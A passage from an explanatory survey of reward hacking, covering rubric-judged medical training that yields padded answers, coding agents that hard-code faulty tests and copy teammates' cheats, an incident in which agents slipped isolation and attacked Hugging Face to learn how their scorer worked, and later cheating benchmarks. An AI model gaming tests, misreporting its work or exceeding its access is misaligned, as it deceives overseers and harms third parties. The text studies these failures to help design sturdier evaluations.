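2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
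3. A language model judge marks each criterion as met or not met in each answer.
4. A formula turns the marks into a reward.
5. Training makes the answers that beat their group's average more likely.

The usual formula is a normalized weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢ·sᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. Criteria for undesirable content have negative weights.

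One question in the dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq because rapid correction is risky.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
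| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of excess acid | 2 |
| Fails to mention the risks of overcorrection | −1 |

Suppose an answer gets everything right but recommends "a smaller dose at first" without giving a number. It scores 17/22, or 0.77, although a nurse reading it wouldn't know how much to give. An answer that recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but does nothing else, scores 9/22, or 0.41. Because the score is a weighted sum, points for background material can outweigh points for the one figure the patient needs.

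Rubric rewards do help. On HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, the best version of the method beat training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31%. But in that version, the judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer a single overall rating, rather than the scores for each criterion being summed.

### Credit for content that isn't there

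A rubric reward can go wrong if the judge marks criteria as met when they aren't. To measure this, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. They did this once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models more capable than the judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers on the same criteria but was not used in training.

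Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they list the criteria that the training judge now credits but did not credit at the previous check. The rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. If the training judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 65 of them, the rate is 65%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
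|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rises from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rises from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score before training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Highest HealthBench score | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| HealthBench score at the last check | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine under the weak judge. Some of this rise may not come from the models getting better at fooling the judge, because the judge's random mistakes make up more of the new credit when real improvement slows. But the answers also got worse late in training, when the HealthBench score lost about a fifth of its gain while the training reward kept rising.

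Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds. The examples below are invented, but the criterion is from the study. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

| Judging error | Share | Example of an answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | It compares plasma and red cells but never mentions dilution |
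| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | It calls mild anemia normal in pregnancy, and the judge fills in the reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | It discusses blood volume in pregnancy in general terms |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested judges more directly. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did in 69.8%. In one case, the criterion required asking where the patient lived, and the judge marked it as met even though the answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions.

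Running a panel of strong judges throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign in the trained model's probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the criteria, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score gave no such warning, because it was still rising near the end of training.

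### A better judge and worse answers

Even the strong judge did not prevent the other problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found. They compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. When the panel graded with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

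| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics left out too much. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% concerned errors or things to avoid. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria met on errors and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more incorrect claims.

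Listing the facts that should appear in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. The explanation is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for it is correlational. They also trained each configuration only once. Their instructions for the comparison without a rubric told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which may have added to the preference for the original model.

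### Coverage up, appropriateness down

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the damage on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted-sum reward, in three separate runs, and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage, the number developers usually publish, is the score on criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on physician-consensus criteria, which concern whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, such as whether it clearly states an emergency referral.

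Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a version of the model with 8 billion parameters, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Anyone who saw only the coverage scores would have concluded that the model had improved.

Answers also became about four times as long. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One criterion requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care. In its reply to another user, the model wrote 2,165 characters before advising them to call 911.

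Before any training, the researchers also tested how the reward responded to specific edits. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, one kind of change at a time. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points out of 100, less than the 1.1-point change from merely paraphrasing the answer. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. An answer that dropped its main recommendation but named a checklist item would therefore score higher than the original.

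The small penalty for deleting the key advice probably has more than one cause. These medical rubrics sum roughly 30 criteria, so even with a perfect judge, failing the decisive one loses only about 3 points if it has average weight. Fan and Yoon's deletion test suggests that the judge may also have kept giving credit for the deleted advice, which would reduce the penalty further.

### Length, judge and training penalty

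The researchers then changed one thing at a time to find out what caused the fall in appropriateness. All the trained models below used a weighted sum:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
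| Moderate penalty for changing the model | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Strong penalty for changing the model | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42% but hardly changed their appropriateness. Length may still do harm, because the shorter answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. But models trained with other rewards later scored about ten points higher with longer answers, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

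Scores fell after training with every judge, but by different amounts. The main scores came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a different developer, the score fell from 33.7 to 14.4. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, it fell only from 78.0 to 69.8, so a team that evaluated with such a judge would have underestimated the damage.

The training penalty, called a KL penalty, is a common safeguard that discourages a model from moving far from its original output probabilities. Only the strongest setting restored most of the appropriateness, largely by stopping the model from learning, and coverage rose by only 1.8 points.

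The training questions did not cause the harm either. When the researchers trained a model to imitate example answers from the same collection, appropriateness rose to 66.3. This model also matched the researchers' remedy on HealthBench coverage, although it did worse on multiple-choice tests of medicine and science. Each example answer had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so mild selection on a rubric score apparently did none of the considerable harm that 300 steps of optimization did here.

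### All-or-nothing groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups that follow the phases of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group.

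This changes which improvements pay. Take a group of three equally weighted criteria that a model meets with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and assume that meeting one does not affect the others. If the whole group is worth 1, the expected reward is

Sum: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.67

All or nothing: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.16

The payment for improving a criterion is the rate at which the expected reward rises with its probability:

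| Criterion | Payment under the sum | Payment under all or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Met with probability 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Met with probability 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |

Under the sum, a model gains as much from meeting an easy criterion slightly more often as from the same improvement on the one it usually fails. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it gains four and a half times as much from improving on the weak criterion as from the same improvement on either strong one.

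The rule gives a model little reward for improving when it is bad at every criterion. If it meets each of the three criteria with probability 0.2, raising one of those probabilities increases the expected reward by only 0.04 times as much. The researchers saw a related problem when they put the whole checklist into one group. In about two thirds of the sets of answers compared during training, every answer received the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from those sets.

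Grouping also can't penalize anything that the criteria fail to mention. ProRubric therefore adds a failure clause to each group. The clause names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the whole group whatever else the answer contains.

For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorted 32 criteria with a total weight of 233 into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59), discussing possible causes (118), describing the tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). ProRubric still adds up the groups, so a high score in one can make up for a low score in another. An answer that fails to recognize the emergency but passes the other three groups scores 174/233, or 0.75, while one that only recognizes the emergency scores 0.25. A gate on the emergency group, like NAVSIM's gate for collisions, would rank the second answer above the first.

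The next table compares ProRubric with other ways of combining the criteria:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating for the original checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
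| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the sum without losing coverage. The model's reply about the feverish baby was half as long and met both physician criteria. ProRubric also averaged slightly higher than the sum across seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue (46.9 against 45.6). It did slightly worse on ResearchQA, where long lists of methods and findings are useful.

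Appropriateness was still 17.3 points below the untrained model's. With the larger model, ProRubric scored 45.8, down from 62.5 before training. Judges also compared ProRubric's answers with the untrained model's without a rubric. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers about two thirds of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's 80% of the time.

Partial credit within each group worked about as well as the strict all-or-nothing rule, and so did a single overall rating, which requires no regrouping. The strictness of the rule is therefore probably not what matters most, and the researchers do not claim that a strict rule is best. Under all of the better rewards, no criterion earns points by itself.

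Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found that a strict rule can even backfire. They also blame the plain sum, because it gives credit for citing evidence, for example, even when the underlying facts are wrong. On 500 HealthBench questions, a rule that removed all credit when such a prerequisite failed scored 54.6, below the sum's 56.7. A softer rule scored 62.9. It multiplies the credit for a criterion by

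q + (1 − q)·λ

where q is the estimated probability that the answer meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. With q = 0.2 and λ = 0.2, a criterion that would have earned 0.9 earns 0.32. Lv and colleagues argue that hard rules are brittle because judges make mistakes, and one mistake about a prerequisite wipes out everything that depends on it. Their test used rubric scores, so it doesn't show how any of these rules affects appropriateness.

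*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026), a simulated emergency department for testing AI agents, uses an even stricter rule. Failing a single safety-critical criterion sets the whole reward to zero, and models often meet 10 of 11 criteria but score nothing. On tasks with many steps, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 1.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 never did, although they typically met around half of the criteria. Dent warns against using the reward for training in its current form. Some criteria only require the agent to refrain from an action, such as ordering a dangerous drug, and in a small trial agents met 92.9% of these. An agent could learn to earn credit on such criteria by doing very little.

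### Missing criteria or faulty aggregation

The two main studies found the same reversal, but Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to rubrics that leave out important failures, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to the weighted sum.

The original criteria, unchanged, produced better answers when the researchers grouped them or had the judge rate the checklist as a whole, which is the best evidence against adding up the scores for each criterion. But grouping recovered only 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third, and the overall rating recovered 38%. In science, where appropriateness fell by 11.2 points on a separate test, the two changes recovered at most 3.2 points.

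The same paper also shows that a missing criterion can matter about as much as the way the criteria are combined. In a further experiment, the researchers still summed the scores but added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as with grouping. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers do not count this criterion as part of their method because it closely resembles what the physician criteria check. It also had a large weight, between a sixth and a third of the total.

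Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and the two faults make each other worse. A sum cannot penalize padding if no criterion mentions it, and if one does, a model can still make up the loss by collecting other points. ProRubric addresses both faults, since its failure clauses add new content, and removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points. Even ProRubric with the added criterion stayed 11 points below the untrained model, so there may be another cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points to the compensation that remains between groups, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) targets a model's tendency to cater to its training judge.

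### AI judges in place of doctors

No clinician graded the trained models' answers in either of the main studies. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but language models graded whether the answers met them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with physicians on 34 of the consensus criteria. The model's agreement with individual physicians was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.65 between physicians. On criteria about complex responses, its agreement was 0.45, compared with 0.57 between physicians.

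Mahmoud and colleagues also checked their panel against medical and science experts. The panel agreed with them about as well as experts usually agree with one another. But the experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models, one criterion at a time. Neither check shows whether a doctor would share the judges' overall preference between two answers.

Judges can disagree sharply about which model gives better answers. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained on the weighted sum in 262 of 300 comparisons and the untrained model in 3. GPT-5.6-luna, reading the same answers, preferred the trained model in 15 and the untrained model in 151. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, which makes that result more credible.

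Medical answers became longer and less focused in both studies and according to every judge, so the evidence for that change is strong. There is weaker evidence that they became more dangerous. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, the panel lowered its ratings by 1.10 points for relevance but only 0.15 for safety.

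## Teams of AI agents judged by a faulty test

The medical models took hundreds of training steps to learn what their judge would accept. An AI agent that can read the test for its work may find a loophole within a single task, without any training, and its teammates may then read its solution. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how often agents cheat in this situation and how far the cheating spreads. Vaid preregistered all 17 experiments, fixing their design and analysis in advance. The experiments covered 20,111 agents on six frontier models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Vaid did not retrain the models, so agents running on the same model differed only in what they could read.

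### A test that correct code fails

Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench, a set of problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. Suppose a program should square a number, but the test expects 10 for an input of 3. Correct code returns 9 and fails, but an agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 10 whenever the input is 3. The instructions forbade such special cases and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task, so an agent could report the faulty test instead of exploiting it.

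An automated check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it rejected every correct program and accepted the cheats. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round, usually with these labels.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Its main results were:

| Situation | Cheated | Comparison group | Cheated |
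|---|---|---|---|
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% | Agents working alone | 7% |
| Record shows a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% | None in this experiment | |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% | New problem, after an empty record on the last one | 32% |
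| At least one cheating neighbor in a network of 256 | 44% | No cheating neighbor | 2% |

### Permission and method

The difference in the first row comes from a sentence in the team instructions, not from working in a team. The sentence explained that the check accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

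The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Those teams produced their own records, and some problems may simply be easier to cheat on. An agent with such a problem would be more likely to cheat and also more likely to have a teammate who had cheated. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the record and varied only the number of accepted cheats in it:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
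|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

This is stronger evidence, and the effect of a single cheat is still very large.

Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may act as permission, or that the cheat may show agents a method that works. Both seem to matter. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record labeled it accepted than when it was unlabeled or rejected, which supports the idea that the label acts as permission. But most agents copied even a cheat that the automated check had rejected, which permission can't explain.

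Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A probe of its internal activity scored 0 when the model worked alone and 1 when the instructions allowed cheating. An accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabeled one 0.35, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference is weak evidence.

The AI reviewer in the third row ran on the same model as the workers. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers who saw them (34%) went on to cheat. Catching a cheat therefore doesn't prevent more of them. The experiment doesn't show how many of these workers would have cheated anyway, because it had no group with an empty record. In the other experiments, the share of agents with an empty record that cheated ranged from zero to 44%, depending largely on whether their instructions mentioned acceptance.

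### What limited the spread

Claude Opus 5.5, the Anthropic model, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Seeing an accepted cheat made every OpenAI model cheat more often, and had the same effect on two small open models that Vaid tested separately. This ranking may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

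Some changes to the record or the team chat also reduced cheating:

| Change | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| One warning in the chat about an unlabeled cheat | 76% | 15% |
| Two such warnings | 76% | 3% |
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note that the test was faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| A note that the test was faulty (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 95% | 81% |
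| An honest agent's "ABORT" note in the record | 96% | 93% |

Warnings worked much better when the check had not yet accepted the cheat. After one warning in the chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one. A message from the cheater endorsing the cheat made almost no difference.

Cheating was also less common when a new agent took over the second problem. The 70% cheating rate in the main table is for agents that solved both problems in one conversation, so they could still see the accepted cheat and their own earlier work. When the new agent had only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% in the comparison group. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop agents from copying it.

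### Networks of 256 agents

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbors' unlabeled code from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted correct code. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When the 64 honest agents posted warnings, that share was 12% by the end.

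The comparison between 44% and 2% has the same weakness as the one between 94% and 4%, because Vaid did not choose which agents would have a cheating neighbor once the cheat had begun to spread. Honest failures in the record can also lead to cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty.

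On the second problem, no agent copied the planted cheat, and all 3,055 submissions, a third of the experiment's total, followed the rule. So a single cheat can spread through a large network, but whether it does depends heavily on the task.

### Why single-agent tests miss this

In Vaid's teams, gaming spreads from one component to another through the shared record, whereas in the emergency monitor one module's output only changed what the next module had to handle. Testing agents one at a time can't detect this spread or show how quickly small risks add up. If each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating and they choose independently, at least one will cheat in 69% of teams. If the check accepts that cheat, most of the team may copy it in the next round. A developer who measured 7% in single agents would then greatly underestimate the rate in the team.

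It is uncertain how far these findings apply to ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass. In real projects most tests are presumably correct, so agents can usually pass honestly and have less reason to copy a cheat. The form of the cheat also affected how often agents copied it. In one comparison, they copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

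The total of 20,111 also overstates the independent evidence, since the paper counts an agent again in every round. Nearly half of the total comes from 2,292 agents in the networks, each counted in four rounds. Counting each agent once gives at most about 12,400. About 80% of the total ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so there is much less evidence about other models. Vaid discloses a stake in a startup that builds many-agent simulations of companies.

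### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents had tasks they could not solve and a place to share messages. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

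OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway.

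Both reports say that the agents acted partly to get better scores. OpenAI calls attempts to cheat on the tasks a main cause of the incident. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues add that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the evaluation. They conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers.

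Most of the agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

Some agents ran experiments that helped the group but risked failing their own task, so the score was not the only influence on them. This is almost the opposite of free riding under a shared reward, because the evaluation scored each agent separately. OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another and rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible. It also found that attempts at complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced them.

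The incident fits Vaid's finding that cheating spreads when agents can read one another's work. But there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of these agents would have cheated as much alone.

The outside investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and that staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

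### Whether newer models cheat less

In early December 2026, news sites reported that the latest agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company. Its reward hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and averages the rate over 25 scenarios. The benchmark covers 20 models, including these:

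| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Both Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which suggests progress at Google. However, the comparison is uneven because models sold as "Flash" are usually smaller and cheaper. The differences at the top of the table are tiny. A model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 0.8%.

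Gray Swan also counts behavior other than gaming a test as cheating. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Tests of hacking skill earlier in the year gave less favorable results. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Telling them not to cheat, and warning that they would fail if they did, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models, however, cheated more under a stricter prompt. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of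 them would not admit to cheating when asked.

A newer model can also behave worse than its predecessors. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model took unauthorized actions in simulated cyber evaluations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. To see what the model would attempt, AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such actions. This result doesn't contradict GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate in Gray Swan's test, because GPT-6.2 Astra is a later version and that rate is for ordinary tasks.

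Vaid's experiments also show no steady improvement. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated more often than the much older GPT-4.1, whether or not the record contained an accepted cheat. The experiments included no GPT-6 model, so they can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would still cheat so rarely after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

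## Designing evaluations that are harder to game

Models that cheat less would solve only part of the problem. Engineers calculated when the CARLA cars should stop, and the medical models learned to pad their answers through ordinary training. Evaluators can also make the scores harder to game, but each method has a drawback.

### Scores that can't hide a loss

US hospitals report hundreds of metrics, which the federal Medicare agency condenses into a star rating. Critics have found that the ratings encourage hospitals to choose patients in ways that keep readmission rates low. In 2003 the healthcare company Pacificare began rewarding hospitals for performing certain procedures, and several unrewarded measures got worse. Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024), in *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, cite these cases as motivation, though their own examples use constructed numbers.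 They ask how an agency could summarize many metrics in a few scores without causing these problems.

Let f be the list of a hospital's metrics, with higher numbers meaning better results, and let S(f) be a shorter list of published scores. Writing f′ ≥ f means that f′ is at least as good as f on every item in the list. Kabra and colleagues consider two conditions:

- Improvement: if S(f′) ≥ S(f), then f′ ≥ f. A hospital can't raise its scores, or even keep them level, while getting worse on any metric.
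- Optimality: if no achievable result beats f on the scores, none beats f on the metrics. One result beats another if it is at least as good on everything and better on something.

Each score must be one of the original metrics or a weighted combination of them, and the aim is to publish as few scores as possible.

If every two-point gain a hospital makes on preventing pneumonia deaths comes with a one-point gain on preventing Covid deaths, the agency can publish either metric alone. But suppose the second metric is avoiding unnecessary antibiotics, and every two-point gain on pneumonia comes with a one-point loss on antibiotics. A single score a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the pneumonia and antibiotic metrics and a₁ and a₂ are their weights, then changes by 2a₁ − a₂. If this change is positive, hospitals can raise their score by overusing antibiotics. If it is negative, they can raise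 it by letting more pneumonia patients die. If it is zero, trading one metric for the other leaves the score unchanged, so neither loss shows up in it. The agency therefore has to publish both metrics.

The main result generalizes this example. The improvement condition requires at least as many scores as there are independent directions in which the metrics can move. One number is enough only if all the metrics rise and fall together. If every metric can change independently, the agency has to publish at least as many scores as there are metrics. (The proof assumes that some achievable result leaves room to move a little in each of those directions.)

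Optimality is a much easier condition to meet, since any weighted sum with positive weights meets it. A system with the highest achievable sum can't improve on one metric without getting worse on another. But a system that is still improving its sum can get worse on a metric, as the medical models did when they met more criteria about content and fewer about errors.

Subtracting some metrics can reduce the number of scores needed, but the scores may then seem unfair. In one of Kabra and colleagues' examples, four metrics always satisfy f₁ + f₃ = f₂ + f₄. The agency needs four scores if it can't use negative weights, but only three if it can. One of the three is (3f₁ + 3f₂ − f₃ − f₄)/4. If a hospital gained a point on both f₃ and f₄ and its other metrics stayed the same, this score would fall by half a point, although its other two scores would each rise by a point.

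The method also requires knowing in advance which metrics move together, and this is the kind of regularity Goodhart warned about. If the agency publishes only pneumonia deaths because Covid deaths have always followed the same pattern, a hospital can break the link by moving nurses from the Covid ward to the pneumonia ward. The theorem is a strong argument for publishing the separate measurements alongside any combined score, but its guarantee doesn't cover metrics that nobody put on the list.

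### Four strategies against gaming

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) names four strategies for keeping people from exploiting the gap between a metric and its goal. Each strategy requires giving up some of the properties he says a good metric should have, which include quick feedback, simplicity, fairness and trust.

| Strategy | How it hinders gaming | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
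| Secrecy | People can't aim at a measure they don't know | Trust, and guidance on what to improve |
| Randomization | No part of the measure is certain to count | Equal treatment, unless luck averages out |
| Diversification | A trick that raises one measure leaves others unchanged | Simplicity and low cost |
| Deciding the measure afterward | There is nothing to aim at while the work is going on | Quick feedback, and protection against evaluators who pick a measure to suit a favorite |

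Manheim gives the example of a teacher who secretly grades students by where they sit. Their seats reflect their motivation to some extent, as long as they don't know about the metric. Once they find out, they will change seats, and where they sit will no longer reveal anything about them. The example also shows why people object to secret metrics, since no student would accept such a grade as fair.

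CARLA's published formula is an argument for keeping scoring formulas secret, because teams could use it to calculate the best stopping distance. But teams can sometimes work out what they need through repeated testing. CARLA's test routes were secret, and Renz and colleagues still found a good stopping distance by submitting several versions to the official server. Secrecy can also give agents a reason to attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

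Transparency lets outsiders find mistakes. Zimmerlin and colleagues could explain the flaw in the CARLA score and propose a repair because the formula was public. Zhu and colleagues could find the three blind spots in NAVSIM because its software was also public. Manheim adds that the law may require transparency, and that fewer people will enter a prize competition if they fear unfair treatment.

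In these two cases, the faults were in the scoring rule, which benefits from public scrutiny. Keeping test cases secret protects against a different problem, developers tuning a system to the particular examples. Publishing the rule while hiding and regularly replacing the test cases therefore seems the best compromise for a benchmark. In training, hiding the rule achieves much less. The medical models answered without seeing their checklists, but they learned what earned points from thousands of rewards based on those checklists.

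### Randomization in training

*Rubric Dropout* tests whether randomization works better. At each training step, the method removes a random share of the criteria from a question's checklist, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all the answers being compared on the same reduced checklist, so the comparison stays fair.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the models' answers on separate benchmarks. This stronger judge costs about 20 times as much and is too expensive to use for every training answer. Without dropout, the largest medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%.

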